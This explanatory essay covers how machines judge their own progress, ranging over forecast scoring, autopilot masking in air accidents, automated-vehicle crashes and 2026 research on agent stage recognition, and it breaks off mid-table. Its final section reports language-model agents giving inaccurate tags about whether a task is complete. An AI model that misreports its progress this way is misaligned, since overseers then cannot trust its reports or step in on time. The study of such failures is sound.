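# Why machines struggle to judge their own progress

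## What it means for a machine to judge its own progress

Progress appraisal is the judgement of how far a task has come and whether it is likely to reach its goal as expected. People make this judgement when they check the clock halfway through an exam or tell a client that a delivery will be late. Machines now carry out long tasks too. Autopilots fly aircraft, driving systems steer cars, and agents (software systems or robots that take a series of actions towards a goal with some independence) write programs and search buildings. A long-standing complaint about automation is that it fails without warning, or reports trouble too late for anyone to correct it.

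In *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008) traced that complaint to a gap in what machines can work out about themselves. They wrote that machines may have very detailed access to their own internal functions but are still "typically oblivious to the future implications of their current state". Machines also tend to miss facts about their surroundings that affect whether they can do the job. A car's computer can register fuel level and coolant temperature many times a second, but those readings don't show that the next filling station on the road closed an hour ago.

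The meaning of a reading depends on something outside it, so more sensors of the same kind would not close the gap. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives the example of a marathon runner in hospital, whose resting heart rate can lie below the alarm threshold that many hospitals use. The alarm sounds repeatedly even though the monitor has measured the pulse correctly, because the threshold doesn't suit this patient. Feltovich and colleagues similarly argue that an object is a resource only for a particular purpose in a particular context. For example, a robot with its battery at 30 per cent may have plenty of charge to cross a room but too little to cross a harbour.

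A machine can miss what is happening around it, including what other agents are doing. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011) describes a team of simulated attack aircraft that had to change plan at a way-point. When one aircraft's sensor failed to register the way-point, that aircraft flew on while its teammates switched to the next plan. No agent detected this failure or any of the others in the paper's collection, because each program treated the absence of messages as a sign that the team was still acting together. Human observers usually noticed quickly, without knowing the cause, because they could see one aircraft behaving differently from the rest.

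### Joint activity and the need to coordinate

Feltovich and colleagues were interested in joint activity, where one party's actions depend on another's, so they must coordinate. The idea comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended it to relay races, road traffic and football coaching, and set two criteria for it: the parties intend to work together, and their work is interdependent. By this definition, two researchers who each write half of a paper and join the halves at the end are working in parallel rather than jointly, because neither has to adjust to the other.

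An example from the 2008 paper shows when progress appraisal is useful. Joe and a colleague are flying from different cities to the same airport and plan to share a rental car. Joe's flight leaves late, and he phones to say so. The delay is short, so the colleague gets something to eat and waits. If Joe had expected a long delay, they might have travelled to the hotel separately. The colleague's choice depends on Joe's estimate of when he will arrive, which is useful only while the colleague can still choose. If every flight ran exactly to schedule, they could meet at the rental desk without following each other's progress.

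Klein and colleagues argue that joint activity rests on a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to do the work of coordinating. One of its terms is that a party who intends to drop out must tell the others. A machine that cannot detect that it is about to fail cannot give that warning, however carefully its designers have written its messages.

How much this matters varies from task to task. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) classes a remark such as "I'm running late" as soft interdependence, meaning help that improves a team's work but isn't strictly necessary to finish it. Joe and his colleague would both have reached the hotel without the phone call. Johnson and his colleagues suggest that such help separates great teams from good ones, though they offer this as an observation, without measurements. It matters more when time is short and the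 parties' actions are tightly coupled, because both leave less room for error and less time to adjust.

People can also assess a machine's progress instead of leaving the machine to do it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, asked designers to let users see what an automated system is doing and will do next, and to let them redirect it. Jalaeian and colleagues similarly advise that a display should show the current value beside past and expected values, so that a person can interpret it. This works as long as a competent person is watching. It works less well when one person supervises several machines or has gone to do something else, which is often the reason for having the machine. Feltovich and colleagues therefore wanted the machine to make part of the judgement itself and to warn of failure in advance.

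### Progress towards what, for whom, and by when

No one can judge progress without first specifying a goal and a point of view. Two baseball teams in the same game agree on the inning, and therefore on how much of the game remains, but disagree about how well it is going. Teammates can disagree too, because each also has their own part of the work to worry about.

Feltovich and colleagues take a more serious example from a book about Kosovo. Before the violence of March 2004, political officers in the United Nations mission saw progress in ethnic relations. More displaced Serbs were returning, the police had recruited more officers from minorities, and Belgrade and Pristina had begun talks on practical matters. Meanwhile, the territory's elected assembly had marginalised its minority members, and murals in its refurbished hall showed only the Albanian view of history. Someone who counted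 returns and recruits would have judged progress differently from someone who watched the assembly, even if both had their facts right.

Machines can judge their progress far more easily on some tasks than on others. A robot moving toward a target at a known distance can compute its progress by subtraction. Feltovich and colleagues expected the problem to be "daunting" when progress depends on combining several uncertain estimates, and perhaps several people's ideas of what the work is for.

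Time complicates matters further, because the moment by which a task must finish can come from different places. The 2008 paper describes four kinds of timing:

- Fixed deadlines. A funding body sets a closing date for proposals, and everyone knows it in advance. A machine needs a clock and an estimate of its own remaining work.
- Dependence on other processes. A scientist cannot write her part of an article until a colleague has analysed the data. Her real deadline moves with his progress, so each needs some report or estimate of how far the other has got.
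- Outside influences. Air traffic control waves a pilot off from the planned landing site, and he must find another within reach of his remaining fuel. Weather, local rules and lost radio contact belong here too. The machine has to watch conditions that were no part of its original plan.
- Results that lose their usefulness. A photograph of an active battlefield goes out of date sooner than a weather report for the same place, and a geological survey lasts longer still. An appraisal has to take account of what the recipient will do with the result, and when.

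A machine with perfect records of its own work could handle the fixed deadline and still misjudge the other cases. The remedy also depends on the kind of case. If a result will arrive too late to be useful, Feltovich and colleagues note, the parties can put more resources into the work or get the result elsewhere. Sometimes the recipient can start with a partial result.

The 2008 paper's authors call it an essay and present the abilities they want from machines as goals, not accomplishments. It includes a field demonstration in which two people and seven robots surveyed a port for obstacles and explosives, then had to seal off the area and search for an intruder. The robots followed rules about when to notify people, for example when an action had finished or failed. They could not yet make finer appraisals, such as that a robot was struggling or running late, and the authors left that to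 future work. Johnson, Intlekofer and colleagues describe the system behind the exercise, which also had to support two-way spoken dialogue, in *Coordinated Operations in Mixed Teams of Humans and Robots*. The essay includes no measurements of how often machines misjudge their progress or how much the notification rules helped, and it provides no count to support its claim that poor appraisal contributed to some automation disasters.

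Designers still want agents to judge their own progress. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing AI agents, includes the principle that an agent should track the progress of its task and show its status to the user. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of eight characteristics of a good partner in joint activity. The list separates monitorability, which lets others appraise the partner's progress, from self-assessment, the partner's grasp of its own limits. Attig and colleagues built a questionnaire from the list and tested it with a companion scale in three studies with 409 participants. The questionnaire measures how cooperative a partner seems to the person working with it, so an agent could score well and still be wrong about how its task is going.

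### From a reading to a warning

"Judging its own progress" covers several operations, and a system can be good at one and poor at another. Seven are worth distinguishing: reading the state, recognising the stage, estimating what remains, forecasting success, checking the forecast's assumptions, reporting, and warning. Suppose a hospital robot sets off at 15:30 to carry a blood sample from a fourth-floor ward to a basement laboratory, where a courier leaves at 16:00.

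1. Read the state. The sensors give the robot's position, its battery charge and the fact that its compartment lid is shut. All of these values are correct.
2. Recognise the stage. The software takes the shut lid to mean that the robot has the sample. In fact a nurse closed the lid on an empty compartment, and the robot is now delivering nothing.
3. Estimate what remains. Suppose that the sample is aboard after all, so that the software has the stage right. It allows four minutes for the trip because it learned its averages at night. During the afternoon shift change the trip takes fourteen, and a technician who comes to meet the robot at 15:34 waits for ten minutes.
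4. Forecast success. Now give the robot the right figure, with arrival at 15:44. The software puts the chance of catching the courier at 95 per cent. But the laboratory is short of staff and needs twenty minutes to register and pack a sample, so the sample will probably miss the courier.
5. Check the forecast's assumptions. On a better day packing takes five minutes, and a high forecast is sound when the robot leaves the ward. It relies on a working lift. At 15:33 the lift breaks down, and the robot stands in front of the doors with its forecast unchanged.
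6. Report. A better system detects the broken lift and cuts its forecast to 10 per cent. The screen on the ward goes on showing "en route", because the designers provided only two status messages, "en route" and "delivered".
7. Warn. Even an accurate screen does nothing for a nurse who is with a patient. If a porter needs five minutes on the stairs, someone must send him by 15:50. An alert at 15:55 is true and comes too late.

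Lead time is the interval between a warning and the last moment when anything useful can be done. An alert at 15:35 would have given the ward fifteen minutes. The recipient needs some of that time to respond. Klein and colleagues, following Clark, point out that a person has to attend to a message, perceive its content, understand it and then act on it, and that the exchange can break down at any of these steps.

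An early failure need not ruin everything that follows if the system can report it. *R2 Where Are You?* (Johnson, Feltovich and Bradshaw, 2008) describes an imagined household robot that has to fetch a toolbox, turn off the water to the kitchen and announce when it has done both. It reports that it cannot verify that the water is off. Its owner turns on the tap, finds it dry and shouts that all is well. The robot could not tell whether it had succeeded, but its accurate report pointed the owner to the one check that was needed.

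### How to score a forecast

Forecasting is the easiest step to measure. A success forecast is a stated probability that the current attempt will reach its goal, given what has happened so far. Once the attempt ends, anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome.

Good forecasts have two qualities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 70 per cent of the attempts given a 70 per cent chance should succeed. They discriminate when attempts that succeed get higher forecasts than attempts that fail. Forecasts can have one quality without the other. Suppose a machine attempts ten tasks and succeeds at five. Forecaster A gives every task a 50 per cent chance, which is calibrated but does not separate the successes from the failures. Forecaster B gives 90 per cent to each of the five tasks that succeed and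 80 per cent to each of the five that fail, which separates them perfectly but is poorly calibrated, since none of the tasks given 80 per cent succeeded.

| Measure | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 35 points | 0 points |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. B gives the success a higher forecast in all 25 and scores 1, which is perfect ranking. A ties every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

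The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A is always 0.5 away from the outcome, so its score is 0.5² = 0.25. B is 0.1 away on each success and 0.8 away on each failure, so its score is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.325. Lower is better, so B scores worse than A, even though B separates every success from every failure and A gives the same forecast every time.

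Expected calibration error measures this fault separately. The calculation sorts the forecasts into groups of similar value, finds the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A has a single group, with a forecast and a success rate of 50 per cent, so its error is 0. B succeeded every time it forecast 90 per cent, a gap of 0.1, and never when it forecast 80 per cent, a gap of 0.8, so its error is 0.45. The result depends on the choice of groups. A single group from 80 to 100 per cent would hold all of B's forecasts, and its error would drop to 0.35.

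Overconfidence is the average success forecast minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive. B's forecasts average 85 per cent and its success rate is 50 per cent, so it is overconfident by 35 points. An average like this can hide errors in opposite directions. B's forecasts were 10 points too low on the tasks that succeeded and 80 points too high on those that failed.

Which forecaster is more useful depends on the decision. Someone with time to inspect only five of the ten tasks should use B, because the five with the lowest forecasts are the ones that fail. A doesn't help them choose which to inspect. But if a task is worth starting only when its chance of success exceeds 70 per cent, someone relying on B would start all ten, and half would fail.

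B's fault is also easier to repair. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating tasks with different success rates, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes were to begin with. For A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.25, and for B it is 0.325 − 0.25 + 0.25. Someone who has seen B's record can treat its "90" as 100 per cent and its "80" as zero, which reduces the Brier score on these ten tasks to 0. Relabelling cannot improve A, because its forecasts contain no information about which task will fail. However, the repair requires a record of past outcomes, and ten tasks are a small sample. It also assumes that the next tasks resemble the old ones.

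None of the four measures accounts for when a forecast was made. If B made its forecasts only in the last second of each task, its AUROC would still be 1, but the forecasts would come too late for anyone to act on them.

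## How automatic control hides trouble until it fails

Automatic controllers often hide a growing problem until they can no longer correct it, even when every part works as designed. A feedback controller compares a system's actual state with the desired one and corrects any difference. An autopilot holding a plane's wings level, for example, turns the control wheel when the plane starts to roll. If something pushes the plane harder and harder to one side, the autopilot turns the wheel further and the wings stay nearly level. Someone watching only the wings sees a normal flight until the autopilot can't turn the wheel any further.

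### A model of masking

A small model with made-up figures shows how compensation masks trouble. A disturbance, meaning anything that pushes the system away from its desired state, starts at zero and grows by 1 unit a minute. The controller can offset at most 10 units, which is the limit of its authority. At minute t:

Effort = t or 10, whichever is smaller

Visible error = t − effort

| Minute | Disturbance | Effort | Authority in use | Visible error |
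|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 60% | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0, about to grow |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 100% | 2 |

An alarm on visible error sounds at minute 10, when the controller has already reached its limit. An alarm at 60 per cent of maximum control effort sounds at minute 6 and leaves four minutes to act. The second alarm needs no new sensor, because effort is the command that the controller sends to the machinery. The number was already available, but nothing compared it with the limit. The machine could also estimate when it would reach the limit by dividing the remaining effort by the rate at which effort is growing. At minute 6 that gives (10 − 6) / 1 = 4 minutes.

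Masking also makes a handover harder. Someone who switches the controller off at minute 9 removes 9 units of correction at once. They must immediately supply the same correction themselves, for a problem they could not see a moment earlier.

An alarm on effort also has weaknesses. If the disturbance grows to 7 units and stays there, the alarm at minute 6 is false, because the controller can offset it indefinitely. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent avoids that false alarm but cuts the warning to one minute. If the disturbance jumps from 1 unit to 15 in a second, no threshold gives useful warning.

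### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power at 41,000 feet. The remaining engines then pushed the plane to the right. A pilot would normally correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the control surfaces on the wings, up to the equivalent of about 22 degrees of control wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives these readings from the flight recorder:

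| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Centred | Level | The engine fails to speed up with the other three |
| 10:12:42 | About 7° left | 2–3° left | The engine stops producing power altogether |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left | Airspeed is falling |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | About 3° left | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° left | Level | The plane is rolling slowly to the right |
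| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right | The roll is speeding up |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, returning to centre | 64° right | The captain disconnects the autopilot |

The plane rolled onto its back and dived. The captain regained steady flight at about 9,500 feet, and two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

For two and a half minutes, the autopilot kept the wings within about 4 degrees of level while using up the roll control available to it. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. The NTSB concluded that, apart from the falling airspeed, only the position of the control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly check its position. The NTSB wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

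The recorder's figures also roughly test the model. Sixty per cent of 22.9 degrees is 13.7 degrees, and the wheel passed that angle between 10:12:40 and 10:13:10. An alarm there would have sounded at least half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit, and at least 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. The handover also matched the model's prediction. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the wheel returned to centre within a few seconds, which removed the correction while the plane was already banked at 64 degrees.

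Masking explains only part of this accident. After 10:13:58 the plane's attitude indicator showed a growing right bank, but the captain missed it for most of a minute because he was watching the airspeed indicator next to it. The NTSB named his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. His training manual told pilots to trim the rudder after an engine failure until the wheel was roughly centred. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and both had continued to their destinations.

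### Roselawn

On 31 October 1994 American Eagle flight 4184, an ATR 72 propeller plane, crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. According to *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the plane circled in icing conditions while waiting to approach Chicago. It then began descending to 8,000 feet with the autopilot engaged, and rolled without any command from the crew.

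The NTSB attributed the loss of control to a "sudden and unexpected" reversal of the forces on the ailerons, the hinged panels that make a plane roll. So this may not be another case of masking, even though ice had been building up while the autopilot flew. Air flowing over an aileron normally pushes it back towards neutral, but the airflow behind a ridge of ice drove it further out. According to NTSB findings that the FAA posted in 2022, holding the wings level would have taken 60 pounds of force on the control wheel at the start of the reversal.

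In the model's terms, the disturbance jumped even though its cause grew slowly, so an alarm on control effort might have given little or no warning. A useful alarm would have had to measure how close the ailerons were to reversing. According to findings by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, that the FAA posted in 2022, neither the manufacturer nor the American and French authorities had anticipated this mechanism before the crash.

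The two agencies disagreed about how much the crew should have foreseen. The BEA blamed the crew for staying in icing conditions against company policy, and argued that the airline had received warnings that severe icing could make the autopilot disconnect and the plane roll. As Warwick reported, the NTSB largely exonerated the crew. It argued that an explicit warning about the reversal in the flight manual could have prevented the accident. Even on the BEA's account, people had the relevant information, but the autopilot had no way to use it.

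### Tempe

Road accidents leave much less time. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records, the automated system was in control and an operator sat in the driver's seat. Two secondary accounts of the investigation, by Smart Cities Dive and in DeepLearning.AI's *Blind Spot*, give the sequence:

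- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected the woman. It then switched its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and restarted its tracking each time, so it could not predict her path.
- 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the vehicle's lane. The system planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, the system classed the situation as an emergency. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because both behaved erratically.
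- About 0.2 seconds before impact, the system alerted the operator that it had begun to slow down.

This case differs from masking because no controller was compensating for a growing disturbance. The vehicle's software had detected an object but had not determined that the vehicle was about to hit a person. But the changing labels were a sign that the software had no reliable interpretation of what was ahead. That sign was available for more than four seconds, and the operator received no alert about it.

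Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that revised software would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. It also reported that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device. Uber had cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one less than five months before the crash.

### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), a report by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, examines 16 crashes in which cars using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Forward-collision warnings activated immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency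 braking intervened in about half. In crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

These figures show that Autopilot's control ended late, but the reason is unclear because NHTSA's account doesn't include when the software first detected each stopped vehicle. Autopilot may have detected the vehicles too late, or it may have detected them earlier and failed to respond.

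In October 2024 NHTSA opened a newer investigation into how Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), assesses its own vision. FSD also requires supervision. Its software should detect when glare, dust or other conditions have degraded the cameras' view, and then warn the driver. NHTSA (2026) moved the investigation to a more detailed stage in March 2026, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and listed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

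According to CleanTechnica (2026), NHTSA said that in the crashes it reviewed, the system "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility" "and/or" gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The "and/or" matters because a camera system that cannot detect its own poor vision needs a different repair from one that detects it but delays the alert. Carscoops reports that NHTSA found further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The crash count may be too low because of limits in Tesla's data.

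NHTSA had not settled the matter by 2 July 2026, when it wrote to Tesla describing a "potential failure" to alert drivers in time and asking for more information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*).

### "Strong, silent" automation and the case for feedback

Researchers had described part of this problem long before the road accidents. Feltovich and colleagues credit Sarter, Woods and Billings with the phrase "strong, silent systems", and apply it to automation that offers only two modes, fully automatic and fully manual. Such a system is strong because it can act without help, and silent because it shows people little about what it is doing. Its operators have almost nothing to do until it fails, when they suddenly have too much to do.

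Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed accidents on automatic equipment giving people too little feedback, rather than on "overautomation" as critics had. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to the first officer. In both cases the captain is no longer flying the plane. The autopilot would keep turning the wheel further without alerting the captain, but a first officer who had to do this would probably mention it, and the captain would start looking for the cause.

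Norman supported the comparison with a pilot's report from 1987. An autopilot had been compensating for a growing weight imbalance as fuel leaked from one wing. The second officer told the captain that the level in one tank was falling when it should not have been, but did not yet know what was wrong. This prompted the captain to look for the cause. The captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and asked the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The plane began to roll, which confirmed the imbalance.

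People can also fail to give feedback. Norman described a commuter plane that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after the captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The captain rarely answered the first officer's calls even when he was well, so his silence did not alert the first officer. Since automation was not to blame, Norman took the crash as evidence that the missing feedback was the main problem.

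He attributes the missing feedback to the designer's task, which is to make a device control something. The device can do that without showing how hard it is working, and this information becomes useful only when the device reaches a situation it cannot handle.

Norman conceded that the feedback was already there in all of his cases. Both autopilots turned the control wheel, and anyone in the cockpit could have looked at it. He later took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer failed to notice the wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident. This was a single trial, but it suggests that people won't necessarily notice a number just because it is displayed.

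Adding more alarms would not easily solve the problem either. Norman warned that alarms with a single fixed threshold were already too numerous and unreliable. He wanted equipment to give people continual information in a form they could absorb without irritation, but admitted that no one yet knew how to build it. A programmer could easily write a monitor for excessive wheel movement or fuel loss, but it was harder to catch the next problem, in a system that no one had thought to monitor.

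### Testing the two diagnoses

Better feedback can help only if the machine has something useful to report, so it matters whether the machine failed to detect the danger, had the relevant information but did not report it, or reported the danger too late.

| Case | Information in the machine | What reached people | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006 | Control effort rising to its limit | A turned wheel, but no alert | Not reported |
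| Roselawn | No known measure of the coming reversal | A sudden roll | Not detected |
| Tempe | An object with an unstable label | An alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Danger detected late, then reported later still |
| Autopilot crashes | Time of first detection not given | In most cases, a collision warning just before impact | Reported too late; detection unclear |
| FSD in poor visibility | Camera images of reduced quality | Alerts just before the crash, or none | Not detected or reported too late; still under investigation |

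China Airlines 006 is the case that best fits both diagnoses. The autopilot acted with considerable power and gave no alert, though a single comparison of how hard it was working with its limit would have provided one. The "two modes" part fits less well, because the autopilot had intermediate settings. Before disconnecting it, the captain had switched off only its altitude control and used a dial to lower the nose.

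NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering by hand, and switched off its automatic steering if they persisted. Competing systems paused their steering assistance and then resumed it. NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, although the car's computer had registered the change. The cruise control kept working. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than five seconds after the steering switched off.

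Both diagnoses have limits. At Roselawn, an autopilot that gave the crew more feedback still could not have warned them of a danger its designers had not foreseen. At Tempe, the system's most serious fault was in recognising what was in front of it, and an instant alert 1.2 seconds before impact would still have left the operator very little time. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman pointed out that an aircrew may have minutes to respond when automation fails, while a driver might have a second. Feedback in a car therefore has to begin before the emergency does.

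### How much was inattention?

The main rival explanation, for which there is strong evidence, is that the operators weren't paying attention. In the China Airlines case, the NTSB found that the crew had more than enough time to prevent the loss of control. Norman wrote that they did not have enough time, but he counted from when the autopilot reached its limit, while the NTSB counted from when the engine lost thrust, more than two minutes earlier. If the captain had followed his training when the engine lost thrust, the autopilot would never have reached its limit.

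Road crash data show the same pattern. NHTSA's 2024 analysis includes 109 frontal Autopilot crashes with enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19 of those. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

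The design of automated systems is partly responsible for their operators' inattention. Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can enlarge the human operator's problems instead of removing them. The NTSB's 1986 report cites research showing that people are poor monitors, and that someone who has only been watching needs time to understand the situation before taking control. Norman later argued that automation is most dangerous when it works nearly all the time, because its supervisors learn to expect it to work.

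NHTSA similarly found that Tesla's Autopilot combined broad operating capabilities with weak measures to keep drivers engaged, and it treated the resulting inattention as foreseeable. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models equipped with Autopilot after concluding that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances.

Accident files cannot show how the blame divides in general, because they leave out the flights and journeys on which automatic compensation or an attentive person prevented an accident. Norman noted that accident rates had fallen as aircraft automation increased. NHTSA could not establish a reliable crash rate for Autopilot, because Tesla received data mainly from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

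The crashes into emergency vehicles show how a machine can misjudge its supervisor as well as itself. Autopilot checked whether drivers were engaged by detecting their hands on the steering wheel. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, every driver's hands were on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Four received no reminder to pay attention during their last use of Autopilot.

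## Recognising which stage a task has reached

The hospital robot misjudged which stage its task had reached because its software treated a shut lid as a sign that the sample was aboard. One way to reduce such errors is to use landmarks, which are recognisable events or partial products that should appear if a task is going as expected.

### How landmarks work

For the hospital robot, the method has four steps:

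1. The software starts from a model of the task: load the sample, ride the lift to the basement, hand the sample over.
2. The model supplies expected events for each stage. When a nurse loads the sample, the compartment should get heavier and the lid should close.
3. The software records the events it observes. The lid has closed, but the weight hasn't changed.
4. The software compares the two lists. One landmark for loading is missing, so the robot is still at the loading stage and should not leave.

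The shut lid is a weak landmark because a nurse can close it on an empty compartment. A good landmark nearly always appears when a stage is complete and rarely otherwise. Even a good landmark can be missing for several reasons, such as an empty compartment or a broken scale. One of the simulated attack aircraft also missed its way-point because of a sensor failure.

The method depends on knowing the steps in advance, which is difficult when a task is unfamiliar. A programmer looking for the cause of a crash may rule out ten possibilities without knowing whether two or two hundred remain, so these partial products don't show what share of the work is done.

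Some steps can also be undone. Suppose the nurse loads the sample, then takes it out again to correct the label. If the software only ticks off events, "sample loaded" stays ticked. To catch this, the software would have to treat the landmark as a condition that must still hold, and check the weight again before the robot leaves.

Goals that depend on judgement pose a different difficulty. A patient leaflet may have every required heading and still confuse patients, so the headings can show that a draft is complete but not that it is good. The United Nations officers in Kosovo faced the same difficulty.

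### Learning the stages from examples

Designers can write landmarks by hand for a delivery robot, but a general-purpose agent faces too many kinds of task for that. Two methods from 2026 train a model to identify the stages itself.

The first is for agents that use a language model to choose each action. Such an agent usually rereads its full history of actions and results before every step. Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, replaced that history with a short written record built around the current stage of the task. PABU stands for Progress-Aware Belief Update. At each step the model receives:

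- the user's request and the latest result
- a description of the current stage, such as locating an object
- the actions it has already tried in that stage, and those now available
- earlier results that it chose to keep

The model then decides whether to keep the latest result, updates the description of the stage, and chooses the next action, in that order. If the stage is unfinished, the description stays the same and the last action goes on the list of attempts so that the agent doesn't keep repeating it.

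To create training examples, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to find the actions that each successful run would have failed without. The model then wrote a stage description for each of these actions, in effect extracting landmarks from the runs.

Across eight environments, the trained agent completed 81.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 65.4 per cent for the best earlier method. This is a gain of 15.6 percentage points, or 23.9 per cent in relative terms, which is the paper's headline figure. The agent took 9.5 steps on average, compared with 13.0 for a different earlier method. It did worse than the best earlier method in two environments.

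Much of the benefit may come from better training rather than from tracking the stage during a task. In a separate test on simulated household tasks, an agent trained on every action in the successful runs completed 48.5 per cent of them. Training only on the actions that advanced the task raised this to 80.5 per cent, and replacing the unhelpful actions with useful ones raised it to 84.5 per cent. These last two agents still read their full history. Switching to PABU's short record raised the figure to 90.0 per cent and halved the text the model had to read.

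These results measure whether the agent finished its tasks, not whether its stage descriptions were correct. Jiang and colleagues also note that the agent may adapt poorly to rare failures and unfamiliar observations, because it learned from a fixed set of runs.

The second method estimates progress from video. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called R²VLM on first-person recordings of household and everyday tasks. The model receives a description of the task, a clip of two or four seconds, and its own notes from the previous clip. The notes divide the task into subtasks and mark which ones are complete. After each clip, the model revises the notes, and can merge, split or reorder the subtasks if the video doesn't match its original list. It then estimates progress on a scale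 from 0 to 100.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the correct figure from the steps in each recording:

Progress = 100 × (completed steps + completed fraction of the current step) / total steps

Someone halfway through the third of five steps has therefore reached 100 × 2.5 / 5 = 50. The formula counts every step equally, however long it takes, so estimating the remaining time is a separate problem.

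The training data also paired videos with descriptions of the wrong task. The first few steps in each video matched the description but the later ones did not, so the correct progress figure stopped rising at the first mismatch. This discourages the model from treating all activity as progress.

The results differed greatly between the two sets of recordings:

| Measure | Simulated household agent | People filmed from their own viewpoint |
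|---|---|---|
| Average error in progress | 2.19 points | 19.25 points |
| Progress figure in the range for the correct step | 91.7% | 31.8% |
| Correct about whether the whole task was finished | 98.8% | 76.1% |

If the test moments were spread evenly through each task, always answering "50" would give an average error of 25 points. On the videos of people, R²VLM did only somewhat better, and GPT-5, without special training, had an error of 25.04 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to cluttered scenes and to people doing the same task in different ways. In the simulation, the steps came in a fixed order. Neither set of recordings shows a physical robot.

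The recordings also came from demonstrations in which the correct progress figure never falls, so the published tests provide little evidence about whether the model would notice that someone had undone a step.

### Asking agents which stage they have reached

Most language-model agents have no special training in stage recognition, but the software that runs them often relies on them to signal when a task is finished. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 let a signal from the model decide whether work continues. They then tested how accurately models report their stage throughout a task.

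They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and focused on its telecom problems. They told each model to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

- NEEDS_INFO: the agent is still gathering information.
- READY: the agent is about to act, but nothing has changed yet.
- POST_OBS: something has changed, but the task isn't finished.
- COMPLETED: nothing remains to be done.

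To find the correct tag, Wang and colleagues replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state before looking at the model's tag. They could not tell NEEDS_INFO from READY by the environment's state, so they accepted either tag before the first change.

Of eleven models that ran the full set of tasks, four almost never wrote a tag. The other seven did so at 93 per cent or more of the points where one was due. The accuracy of four successive OpenAI models depended heavily on the stage:

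| Model, in order of release | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
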